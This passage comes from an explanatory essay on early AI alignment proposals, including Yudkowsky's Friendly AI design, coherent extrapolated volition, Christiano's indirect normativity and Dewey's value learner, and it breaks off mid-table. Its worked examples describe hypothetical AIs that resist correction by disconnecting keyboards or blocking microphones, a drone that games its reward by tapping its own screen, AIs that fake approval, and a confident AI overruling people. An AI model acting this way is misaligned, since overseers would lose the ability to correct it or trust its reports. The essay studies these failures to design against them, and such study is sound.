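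Touching a stove corrects a false belief about its temperature, but there is no such direct test for Friendliness. In the simplest version of the design, the AI learns about Friendliness from what its programmers tell it, so what it learns depends heavily on how it interprets their statements.

### What a programmer's statement is worth

The AI starts out believing that its programmers know about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes them to type what they type. What they tell it is therefore evidence about Friendliness, just as seeing a red ball is evidence that the ball is there. Yudkowsky calls their statements "programmer affirmations". The programmers might also tell a young AI that something leads to Friendliness before it can understand why. As the AI gains experience, it can confirm, modify or reject what they said.

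Yudkowsky gives the example of a simple AI that searches through data. It fulfils its users' requests because it is, say, 98% confident that doing so leads to Friendliness. The programmers can tell it when fulfilling a request turned out to be unFriendly, and it can look for a pattern in these cases. It might eventually try out the rule that fulfilling requests from Saddam Hussein is unFriendly.

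Yudkowsky shows how strong this evidence can be with an example of 100,000 possible worlds. The AI is considering an action X and assigns a 90% probability to X being Friendly. In each world, the programmers approve of X, disapprove of it or say nothing.

| What the programmers say | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, given what they say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
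| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| All worlds | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

When the AI hears a statement, it can rule out the worlds in the other rows. After approval, 72,100 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. After disapproval, 9,009 worlds remain, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the chance that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. Silence raises the chance that X is Friendly to 95.24%, because these programmers comment on 91% of unFriendly actions but only 80% of Friendly ones.

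A single sentence can overturn the AI's 90% confidence because the AI thinks its programmers would condemn X in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where X is Friendly, or one in 10,000. Yudkowsky concludes that, in general, a statement's strength as evidence depends mostly on how unlikely you would be to hear it if it were false.

The example contains no payoffs, but the ones from the garage will do, since the AI's initial confidence is the same. If X is worth +10 when it is Friendly and −100 when it is not, acting without consulting anyone averages −1, as before. An AI that acts unless the programmers tell it not to will act after approval and after silence. Its expected score is

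(0.72 + 0.17991) × 10 + (0.001 + 0.009) × (−100) ≈ 8.0.

A perfectly informed owner who always answered would raise the average to 9. Almost all of the one-point shortfall comes from the 1,000 worlds in which X is unFriendly and the programmers either say nothing or mistakenly approve it. An AI that waited for explicit approval would do slightly worse, averaging 7.1, because it would miss many good opportunities when the programmers were silent.

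The AI can treat the programmers' silence as permission here only because the possible loss is moderate. If an unFriendly X loses 1,000 points instead of 100, acting unless told not to averages about −1, while acting only on explicit approval still averages 6.2. Waiting for approval becomes the better policy once the possible loss exceeds about 200 points. An AI that is thinking of transforming the Midwest should therefore wait for explicit approval.

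With these numbers, the AI also agrees with the programmers' veto. In the previous section, a robot that was 99% sure of its plan still wanted to carry on after its owner, who made mistakes one time in ten, stopped it. This AI would have to be about 99.999% sure that X was Friendly before it wanted to ignore its programmers. But that threshold depends on the one in 10,000 figure, for which Yudkowsky had no data. The same proportions appear earlier in the document, in an example about whether curiosity leads to discoveries, where he admits that they are arbitrary and wonders whether an AI should use numerical probabilities at all.

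Another difficulty with the figure is that a young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky recognises that this is circular, but points out that the AI can test their reliability. If the programmers express 99% confidence in each of 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will learn to read their "99%" as 95%. They therefore gain nothing by overstating their confidence to make the AI more obedient.

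The circularity also limits how far the AI can trust its programmers. Suppose it reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are deluding themselves about how reliable they are. Deluded programmers would also vouch for themselves, so nothing they say can remove the doubt, and the AI will never take their word with more than 99.8% confidence. Writing the trust into the source code would not help for long, because the AI would eventually realise that the same programmers wrote the code. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can force a reasonably intelligent machine to trust people absolutely if it has independent grounds for doubt.

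A deliberate lie by the programmers would do more damage than a mistake. If they are wrong about one question, their methods for finding errors may still be sound, and the AI can use those methods to check their answer. But programmers who lie about something basic to the goal system might also have lied about the methods.

### Why the AI would want to stay correctable

Yudkowsky needed the AI to want to receive statements as well as respond to them. He derived this desire from the AI's uncertainty about its goal.

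If a possible future has a 90% chance of matching the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, that future has an 81% chance of meeting the AI's actual goal. Another future with only an 80% chance of matching the description has a 72% chance of meeting the goal, so the AI prefers the first future whether or not it accounts for doubt about the description. Yudkowsky says that this doubt cancels out of most choices because it applies equally to most possible futures. Replacing several utility functions with their average gave the same result in the previous section.

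The uncertainty stops cancelling when an action affects what the AI will be able to learn. Suppose the AI could disconnect the keyboard that its programmers use to talk to it. It would then be stuck with a description that has a 90% chance of being right, and its plan would have an 81% chance of success. If leaving the keyboard connected would raise the chance of having the right description to 99%, the same plan would have an 89.1% chance of success. Disconnecting the keyboard lowers the chance of success by about eight percentage points, so the AI will do it only if it gains more than that in some other way.

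An AI can work out that learning something is valuable without knowing what it will learn. Yudkowsky gives two ways to do this, and the more laborious is to go through the possibilities. If Friendliness turns out to be X, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing X if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it does not. If Friendliness turns out to be Y, it has the same chances of choosing Y. Asking is better in both cases, so the AI does not need to know which is true.

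A more intelligent AI could reason in general terms that asking the programmers is a good way to learn about Friendliness, whatever Friendliness is. This reasoning covers possibilities the AI has never thought of, whereas the proof of Good's theorem starts from a complete list of possibilities. Yudkowsky offers the reasoning as a rule of thumb, without proof. It assumes that the AI will probably learn something about its goal from further data, and that knowing more about its goal makes the AI more likely to achieve it.

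He insists that the wish to learn must come from the outside standard and never from the current description of it. If the AI accepted corrections only because "accept corrections" was on its list of supergoals, it would pursue corrections for their own sake, as the AI in the second dialogue pursued satisfaction. When the wish comes from uncertainty, the AI wants a correction because the correction is likely to be right.

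The AI will therefore want less correction as it becomes more certain, and Yudkowsky soon addressed a version of this problem. His message to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (Yudkowsky, 2002), contains a dialogue in which a programmer discusses the four earlier dialogues with an AI called Aileen. The programmer says that if Aileen's programmers are ever horrified by what it is doing, they are probably right and it is probably wrong, even if that seems impossible. Aileen replies that it might still conclude from its basic reasoning that it was right. The programmer suggests that it could always give some probability to any statement being false, since the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Aileen finds that this makes only a small difference, because doubting everything does not specifically favour doing what the programmers want.

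The programmer then argues from the consequences. If Aileen wrongly gives way, someone can probably fix the mistake later, but if it wrongly refuses, the result may be permanent. For example, suppose giving way wrongly loses 1 point and refusing wrongly loses 1,000. Even if Aileen is 99% sure that it is right, giving way has an expected loss of 0.99 points and refusing has an expected loss of 10. With these numbers, it should refuse only if it is more than about 99.9% sure.

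This gives an AI a reason to defer even when it expects to disagree, which the value of information alone did not. But it assumes that deferring is the more recoverable choice, which is false if the programmers are asking for something irreversible. Aileen also notices that programmers are more likely to be wrong when they contradict their own earlier advice about recognising mistakes in order to win an argument. The programmer agrees, and says that the rule about horrified programmers will not hold for ever, but that Aileen should assume it holds for a little longer than it might think.

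### Uncertainty in name only

Yudkowsky warned that a programmer could appear to follow this design and still build a machine with fixed goals. The programmer might give each supergoal a probability, pass these probabilities on to the subgoals, adjust them from time to time, and make sure the AI can imagine a future in which they have changed. These steps do not guarantee real uncertainty, because the same specification would fit a machine with several fixed goals whose strengths change after certain events and are merely labeled probabilities.

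This matters for the robot that gave coffee a probability of 0.7 and tea 0.3. Suppose its owner is about to say which drink they want, and the robot will then bring that drink. If 0.7 and 0.3 are real probabilities, the robot's expected score from listening is 10, because it will always bring the right drink. If it blocks its microphone and brings coffee, its expected score is only 7, so it will choose to listen.

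Now suppose the numbers are only strengths, so that coffee is worth 7 to the robot and tea is worth 3, whatever the owner wants. The robot still expects the owner to ask for coffee with probability 0.7. If it listens, its expected score by its present values is

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8.

It can get 7 by blocking its microphone. This robot treats the word "tea" as an event that would make it fetch something less valuable, so it has a reason to avoid hearing the word. The two robots behave identically as long as neither can avoid hearing the owner. Nobody would discover the difference until one of them had a chance not to listen, which is why Yudkowsky says such a system gives only a temporary illusion of flexibility.

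He also warned that the supposed supergoals might be proxies for whatever adjusts them. If the right drink is by definition whichever one the owner announces, a robot might do best by getting the owner to announce the one that is easiest to make. This is a smaller version of the problem with the rewired brain in the second dialogue.

The design addresses this problem through the AI's beliefs about what causes the programmers' statements. When programmers call X Friendly because they know something about Friendliness, their statement is evidence about X. A message that the AI typed itself, or extracted from someone whose brain it had rewired, has a different cause and is not evidence about X. An AI that understands this has nothing to gain from faking approval. The safety of the design therefore depends on the AI correctly understanding why its programmers say what they say, as well as on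 attaching probabilities to its goals.

### What the design leaves open

In the simplest version, the AI knows only that there is something called Friendliness and that its programmers know about it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this version doesn't specify where the content of Friendliness comes from. Bostrom's envelope contains a definite written description, but the programmers may have no complete description of Friendliness for the AI to discover, and they may also be wrong. Yudkowsky added two layers to the design, called shaper/anchor semantics and causal validity semantics, to help the AI recover from mistakes in its supergoals, in the structure of its goal system and even in its makers' philosophy.

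The document is also far from a working program. Yudkowsky compares one of its diagrams of the AI's thoughts to a programmer's flowchart. He says that even assigning a single probability of 90% to a description of Friendliness is too crude. A more mature AI would be confident about some parts of the description and less confident about others, and it would know that there were large gaps. He does not give a method for calculating with such beliefs.

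In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) wrote that he thought this vagueness was dangerous. He complained that neither the document nor the institute's shorter guidelines gave rigorous standards for crucial terms such as "programmers' intentions" and "changes to supergoal content", which left their meaning to the programmers or the AI itself. He expected that wealthy companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and define the terms to suit themselves. He also noted that only a superintelligent AI could work out what the full definition of Friendliness required, and that until then an AI's values would depend on its programmers. External reference semantics does not solve this problem, because it makes an AI try to learn what its programmers know or want, and it works just as well when they want something bad.

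### Yudkowsky's later judgement

In the 2002 message, Yudkowsky was still tentatively ready to call the design "structurally inescapable". By this he meant that the AI should be able to recognise anything he could imagine going wrong as a mistake, using its model of him as a fallible programmer. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls that late that year he looked back at an AI design he had proposed in 1997 and realised that it would have been disastrous. He decided that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI and had to stop. He says that even in 2001, when he had already recognised the problem of Friendliness, he did not emotionally believe that he could fail.

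Another essay from the same year, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes what changed his thinking. He had begun to see an intelligent machine as a physical process that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. Its utility function, which could be anything, determines those outcomes. After that, it no longer made obvious sense to him to talk about an AI realising that its goals were not what its programmers had meant. The machine in the first dialogue could realise this and still pursue the same goals.

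This criticism applies to any design that relies on the AI simply noticing its mistake and caring about it. It does not rule out a goal that refers to something outside the machine, like the one in Bostrom's envelope example. But someone has to write that reference into the utility function, and the 2001 document does not explain how.

Yudkowsky eventually regarded the whole document as obsolete, according to comments in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But one commenter knew several people at the institute who thought the document made important points found nowhere else.

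The most direct replacement was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which he presented as an update to the part of the theory that defines Friendliness. It points the AI to what humanity would want after further reflection, and it keeps the caution of the fourth dialogue. If a young AI finds these wishes too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

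## What should the goal point to if the programmers may be wrong?

The Friendly AI of 2001 had to take its programmers' word that they were reliable. If it came to think that they were biased or lying, it would need another way to find out what Friendliness was. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis, and he intended the design's two further layers to help the AI get through it. Both layers have the AI examine the reasons behind its programmers' statements.

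### The causes behind a stated value

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs a city's traffic and pursues a goal called Travelness. Its programmers tell it that Travelness means getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then that it means the same for vehicle 4,384, and so on. Before they reach vehicle 4,145, a falling refrigerator hits them all.

If Travelness is whatever the programmers say at the moment they say it, there is no fact yet about vehicle 4,145. But if their statements have a cause, the AI can make a guess. A scan of their brains would show that they had a general rule about vehicles in mind and were applying it case by case. The AI can act on even a very weak guess. If it assigns a 10% chance that Travelness stays the same over time, and a 10% chance that the programmers would have said 40 miles per hour, it has a 1% chance that it should move the vehicle.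 If it has no reason not to move the vehicle, it will.

Yudkowsky used the word "shaper" for anything that produces or modifies the contents of a goal. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would reject this because they see no reason for it. If the proposer says that she will be unhappy otherwise, they will reply that people are morally equal. If she then says that these people give 90% of all mime performances, that is a factual claim someone can check. The belief in equality is a shaper, and so is the deeper expectation that any exception needs a reason. An AI that learned these shapers, and not only the verdict on surnames, could judge the next proposal for itself.

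The AI could also correct its programmers. Suppose a programmer wants to keep family papers only if there is no copy. She believes she has scanned some old letters, so she tells the AI to throw them out. The AI finds that the scans never saved. It can keep her principle, correct her factual mistake and conclude that the letters should stay.

People often can't say why they hold a value. In Yudkowsky's design, they can mark a statement of that value as an anchor, which tells the AI to look for causes they have not identified. If their argument for banning something turns out to be fallacious, the AI still gives some probability to there being a good reason that nobody has stated, so it does not automatically drop the ban.

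In shaper/anchor semantics, the shapers are causes of the AI's goal, not additional goals, so the AI gains nothing by altering people to fit them. But Yudkowsky expected this layer to need high intelligence, and he thought a young AI's guesses about philosophy were more likely to be useless than right.

### Treating the whole goal system as a possible mistake

The programmers might also be wrong about shapers, or even about how to build a goal system. In the second layer, causal validity semantics, the AI treats its entire goal system, including the code, as the result of a process that began with human intentions and may have gone wrong at any step.

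Yudkowsky compares a mistake in an AI's design to a typo. If an AI sets out to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r", it deletes the "q" because the letter was not part of the plan. It needs no proof that the correct spelling is better. A bug in the AI's code, or a bad theory of goal systems, similarly makes the AI differ from what the programmers were trying to build. The AI's task is then to become what they should have built. If they tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, it should ideally be able to agree and rewrite itself.

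This follows the principle that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". If radiation flips a bit in the AI's memory and changes its goal, the AI can trace the new goal to the radiation and see no reason to respect it. An AI that pursued whatever goal it currently had would defend the new one.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a flaw in the principle. The causes of any value go back to a time before life, when there were no valid purposes to inherit, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. His tentative solution was for the AI to use its values as a whole to judge each part of them, including the history that produced them. This could expose a stray error that conflicts with everything else. It would help much less against a bias in most of the values, since the AI would be using those biased values to judge.

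He also needed the goal to refer to something less personal than one programmer's philosophy. He proposed the features of human psychology that nearly everyone shares, along with the range of human abilities and strengths of feeling. If the AI combined these across all of humanity, he argued, selfish wishes would largely cancel out because each favours a different person, while a shared wish for fairness would add up. In his example, one child wants all of a candy bar and another wants to split it evenly. The fair division is half each, whereas a compromise between their demands would give the first child three-quarters.

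### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the 2004 proposal, makes humanity the target from the start. Yudkowsky introduces it with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what someone would want if they were changed in certain ways, and CEV applies four such changes to everyone.

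The first is that people know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. The second is that they think faster and better, so they notice a simple way to get something instead of insisting on a complicated one.

The third is that they are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

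The fourth is that people have "grown up farther together". People form their values partly by living and arguing with one another, so the AI has to predict how they would influence each other as well as how each would reflect privately. People's wishes also govern the extrapolation itself, so if Fred would not want one of his desires to count, the AI should leave it out.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting procedure. It would first work out what procedure, if any, humanity would want an AI to follow, and the answer might be to replace CEV or shut it down. The programmers would still have to define the first version well enough for it to answer that question.

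### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear, usable answer. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is contradiction, such as not wanting the banana if you got it but complaining if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

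Of spread, muddle and distance, only spread resembles the probabilities in the earlier sections. Spread can arise because the AI is unable to work out what you will want, or because you haven't settled it yet. More evidence can help in the first case. In the second, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep the options open until people decide. Muddle would remain even if the AI could predict you perfectly. Distance limits how far the AI should act on a prediction, even one it is confident about.

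A wish is coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

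These rules would make CEV cautious, but Yudkowsky had doubts about them within two days of writing the essay. A procedure that needs broad agreement before it changes anything is hard to replace if the programmers got it wrong. He moved the rules to a list of features that a later society might want, and said they might appear in the starting procedure only if they did not make that procedure too hard to change.

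In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) place CEV among the "ideal preference" theories of value, which philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had developed earlier. They argue that extrapolation could remove contradictions from people's preferences and leave room for moral progress. They also cite evidence that people know their own preferences poorly. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The result is a reason to be wary of people's explanations, but it does not show that they have a settled preference for an AI to find.

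A person could accept this account of value and still not want to build an AI that pursues CEV. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates the claim that "right" means what we would want after such an extrapolation from the proposal to make that an AI's goal.

### A utility function defined by deliberation

Yudkowsky had left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal precisely enough for a machine to have it as a utility function. Paul Christiano's summary for the forum LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it explain how this would work:

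1. Data from brain scans pick out a mathematical model of one particular person.
2. The definition places this model in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer.
3. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary. They can build themselves a pleasant place to work, create colleagues and simulate whole worlds, including the AI that is trying to predict them.
4. At the end, they output a number. This number is the utility that the AI tries to make as high as possible.

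The AI can reason about the likely result of this process without running it, much as you can tell that the product of a million even numbers is even without multiplying them. If the AI can predict that the simulated people would give a low number to a world in which it tortures someone, it has a reason not to torture anyone.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the idea more briefly. The utility of a world w is

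U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection,

and the AI should choose the act with the highest expected U. In Christiano's version, the definition is fixed once the brain data and the environment are. Like the AI with Bostrom's envelope, this AI has a settled goal whose content it does not know, but here the unknown is the result of a calculation too long for it to carry out.

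Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A critic replied in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that he had formalised how to hand the problem to simulated people, but not how to extrapolate anyone's values. That is true, but Christiano delegated the philosophy on purpose. He thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the rest to someone with more time.

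### Indirect normativity

Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity, a term Christiano had borrowed for his title. In *Superintelligence*, he starts from the problem that "we may not know what we truly want", what is good for us or what is morally right. Any list of values we wrote now would probably contain serious errors. He therefore suggests leaving part of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence, which would be better at it and might see past our confusions.

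The book's main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, with a harmless default, such as shutting itself down, if it finds that nothing is morally right. Both proposals rely on the AI's intelligence to find the answer, but its motive to act on that answer has to come from the goal the designers write. They also have to base the goal on a question that has an answer.

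People who write documents setting out an AI's values can also specify those values indirectly. "Never deceive users" describes a value directly. An indirect instruction would tell the AI to act on what people would endorse after reflection, using the written rules as a first estimate, which gives it a reason to treat the rules as correctable. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a forum essay about planning such a document for a superintelligence, lists CEV among the earlier attempts to solve the problem and includes agreeing on the meaning of the main terms as part of the drafting.

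### Whose volition counts?

CEV still leaves the programmers with the moral choice of whose volitions to include. Yudkowsky defends including everyone by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither he nor they would want the other side to rely on its present beliefs. Neither side would agree to extrapolate only the other's group, so the advice they could both accept is to extrapolate all of humanity.

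Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents still worried that a majority might override everyone else, and asked why the AI should not follow each individual's volition separately. He replied that humanity could start with a collective procedure and vote to adopt an individual one, but could not do the reverse. An individual procedure would also fix in advance who counts as an individual. He worried in particular that an AI extrapolating a six-month-old's mind on its own might not produce an adult human being, because the expectation that babies will grow into people is in their parents' minds, not their own.

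The most serious worry is that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepted as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought it would amount to programmers taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he would let the programmers abandon the project or appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. This limits the programmers' power, but it leaves a minority dependent on one person's veto.

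Christiano's definition starts from a single person, so the result depends heavily on who is chosen. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* objected that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might eventually direct the AI to serve them instead of the living.

### Would the extrapolations agree?

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because one of them has the facts wrong or has reasoned badly, and extrapolation would remove those errors. He also argued that opposing hatreds tend to cancel each other out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. But his evidence that most people want to be better than they are was only an intuition, which he himself called "worthless reasoning".

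There are also reasons to doubt extrapolation. A question posted under *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's deepest norms do little to determine their moral views, which depend heavily on their surroundings and on the competition for status there. Some people may want to protect their present views from further reflection. Extrapolation might not give a stable result even for one person. In Christiano's scenario, the simulated person's first decisions about how to live could affect all the later ones, and a small difference at the start might lead to different values at the end.

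Yudkowsky accepted that the procedure might find that humanity does not want anything in the required sense. The programmers could try a few reasonable variations of the procedure, but they must not force it to produce an answer. If it still found no agreement, it should fail visibly and safely. Failing this way would make disagreement less dangerous, but it would leave the AI without a goal. It would also not detect a case where two reasonable procedures produce coherent results that differ. Yudkowsky was willing to accept whichever result the programmers' choices led to, provided the resulting world was a good place to live.

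### Could an AI work out the target?

Nobody can simulate billions of people growing up together for decades, but Yudkowsky argued that an approximation might be enough. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree on some proposal, without being able to predict any one person's view. He also hoped that approximating would avoid simulations so detailed that they were conscious people, but he admitted that avoiding them might bias the results.

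A commenter on Christiano's proposal showed that a precise definition can be useless to the AI that has it. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition could still pick out the same person through an imaginary search of all possible data, and it would still imply that torture is bad. But an AI that couldn't reverse the hash couldn't work that out from the definition. The reply was that the AI could watch people or ask them, since they resemble the person in the definition. The commenter doubted that this would help at first, because people would have to answer questions about terms such as "torture" that they can't define formally, and the AI would need some model of human beings before it could use what they know.

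Until the AI learns what its goal requires, it may also do harm by gathering resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Another commenter was less worried, because an AI clever enough to take over the world for this goal could probably also see that it should not destroy the world in the process.

Any extrapolation also has to start from people's present values, which are hard to infer from their behaviour. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong show that we can't determine someone's preferences by observing their behaviour if we don't know how rational they are. Fred may have asked for box A because he wants the diamond and is mistaken about where it is, or because he likes box A. CEV has to tell these cases apart because it corrects mistakes but keeps preferences.

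Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using brain research to work out what people value. The brain seems to have several systems for assigning value, and the one that plans ahead may be more consistent than the habits that interfere with it. Researchers might be able to extract a utility function from that system alone. But deciding that this system represents the whole person's values is itself a value judgement, and people might disagree about it.

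### Would a confident AI overrule living people?

If the AI is sure that Fred wants the diamond and that it is in box B, it learns nothing new about what he wants when he asks for box A. Following his volition then means going against his instructions. Yudkowsky thought that people should almost never do this to each other, because they predict badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives. In his view, a friend who has heard your argument and still disagrees should be left to decide. He held a powerful AI to a different standard, and thought it would not be helping Fred if it warned him that a wish was deadly and then granted it because he insisted.

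Yudkowsky had several replies to the fear that CEV would rule over people. What the AI extrapolates includes people's wish to run their own lives and their immediate decisions. He guessed that people would want it to provide emergency help and leave them to shape their own future, and he expected their direct votes to take over as they became wiser. But he also said that if your future self would predictably be horrified by your present choice, the future self's judgment might prevail. People the AI overruled might never learn why, because he thought it should not argue with those who disagreed, or even show them its reasoning. He thought people need to develop their own philosophies.

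How much reason such an AI has to ask people depends on how well their present answers predict their considered ones. Suppose the robot with the garage full of letters wants to do what its owner would approve of after long reflection, with the same payoffs as before. Let q be the chance that her verdict today matches her considered verdict, whichever way that goes. If the robot is 99% sure that she would approve, waiting and obeying is worth

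0.99 × q × 10 + 0.01 × (1 − q) × (−100) = 10.9q − 1.

Going ahead is worth 8.9, so the robot gains from obeying her only if q is above about 0.91, compared with 0.53 for a robot that is 90% sure. An owner who would readily agree with her extrapolated self might meet that standard, but one who would find that self incomprehensible almost certainly would not. A confident AI has the least reason to consult the people it acts for when they are a long distance from their extrapolated selves, which is also when they are least able to check its work.

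It is worthwhile for an AI to ask living people about its target as long as they know something about it that the AI does not. A commenter in *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?* argued that this would be true for a long time. The commenter considered a design wrong if nobody has to answer the AI's questions, and held that nobody should trust a CEV based on brain scans until decades of experience have shown that scans predict people better than people predict themselves. This gives designers a reason to keep the AI asking, but the AI will share that reason only if it doubts its own predictions as much as the designers do.

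Christiano's definition depends even less on living people, because it starts from a recording of one person's brain. What people say later cannot change the target and is useful to the AI only as evidence of what the simulated person would decide. If the AI's goal were instead to do whatever people tell it now, it would always have a reason to get an answer from them, but this would bring back the problem of the programmer with the rewired brain.

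Yudkowsky relied on an off switch as well as the extrapolated goal to keep people in control. Until the final decision to set the AI irrevocably in motion, its programmers could stop it but could not adjust the result to suit themselves. As he put it, "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". The definition of CEV does not guarantee that an AI confident of its extrapolation would leave that switch alone.

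## How does a value learner choose when many utility functions might be right?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a formula for choosing an action while the AI is still unsure what its goal requires, which neither the Friendly AI of 2001 nor CEV had included. He started from a prediction by I. J. Good, the statistician who proved the theorem on free information, that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. Dewey argued that how well human values fared after that would depend on the machines' goals, and that the standard way of giving a machine a goal, by rewarding it, would not work.

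### Rewards and hand-written utility functions

Dewey's agents act in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the full record of both over its lifetime is its interaction history, h. A reinforcement learner receives a number, the reward, as part of each observation. It picks the action y with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | past, y) × (the sum of the rewards still to come in h),

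where P(h | past, y) is the probability of the history h, given what has happened so far and the choice of y.

Suppose a company gives a delivery drone a point each time a customer taps "received" on its screen. A simple drone earns points by delivering parcels. A more capable one might tap the screen itself or write the points into its memory, and if it is built to maximize expected reward, it should do so whenever that brings in more points. Dewey concluded that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that very intelligent ones will often work against people. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* that owners can physically keep a weak agent away from its reward signal, but a strong one has a strong incentive to free its rewards from their control.

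An observation-utility maximizer replaces the sum of the rewards with U(h), a utility function that scores the whole history, so it has no reward signal to capture. The designers can give a low score to any history in which the drone taps its own screen or avoids checking whether a parcel arrived. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes a similar contrast using the experience machine, a thought experiment from philosophy in which a machine offers people pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

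Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, is less sure that this removes the temptation. An agent can't track every detail of the world, so it has to learn which details matter to its goal. Petersen sees only a fine line between simplifying the world to achieve a goal efficiently and simplifying it so that the goal appears achieved.

Histories that stop early cause a more technical difficulty. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study agents with utility functions over histories. Some of an agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so some probability is not assigned to any continuation. Some researchers interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which means designers must decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends in death. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to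 interpret the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

The main drawback of an observation-utility maximizer is that someone has to write U in advance. Suppose the drone's designers write "1 point if the parcel reaches the customer's home address". If the customer rings to say she is at work, the drone learns that nobody will be at home, but it still flies there because her whereabouts don't affect the score. The designers can add this case if they think of it, but they can't think of every case. Everitt and Hutter mention a further problem. The agent evaluates the function using its own internal picture of the world, and if that picture is inside a neural network, the designers may not be able to read it well enough to write a function for it.

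### The value-learner formula

Dewey's value learner considers a whole pool of utility functions. It picks the action y with the highest value of

Σₕ P₁(h | past, y) × [ Σ_U P₂(U | h) × U(h) ].

The terms are:

- P₁(h | past, y) is the agent's forecast, the probability that its life will follow the history h if it now does y. The forecast covers its own later actions as well as what it will observe.
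- U(h) is the score that one utility function in the pool gives to that history.
- P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in h.

The bracket averages the scores that the different functions give to one history, and the outer sum averages over histories.

The agent uses P₂ to judge each possible future by what it would believe about its goal at the end of that future, after observations it has not yet made. It therefore has a reason to gather information before it acts.

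Suppose the drone thinks its user is equally likely to be at home or at work. Its pool contains two functions, and the right one is the one that matches her location. "Home" gives 1 point for a delivery to her home, and "Work" gives 1 point for a delivery to her office. Both give 0 for a delivery to the other place and deduct 0.1 if the drone first makes a detour to see where she is.

| Plan | What the drone sees | Forecast (P₁) | Probability of Home and of Work (P₂) | Average score |
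| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to her home at once | Nothing | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look, then deliver to her | She is at home | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 |
| Look, then deliver to her | She is at work | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 |

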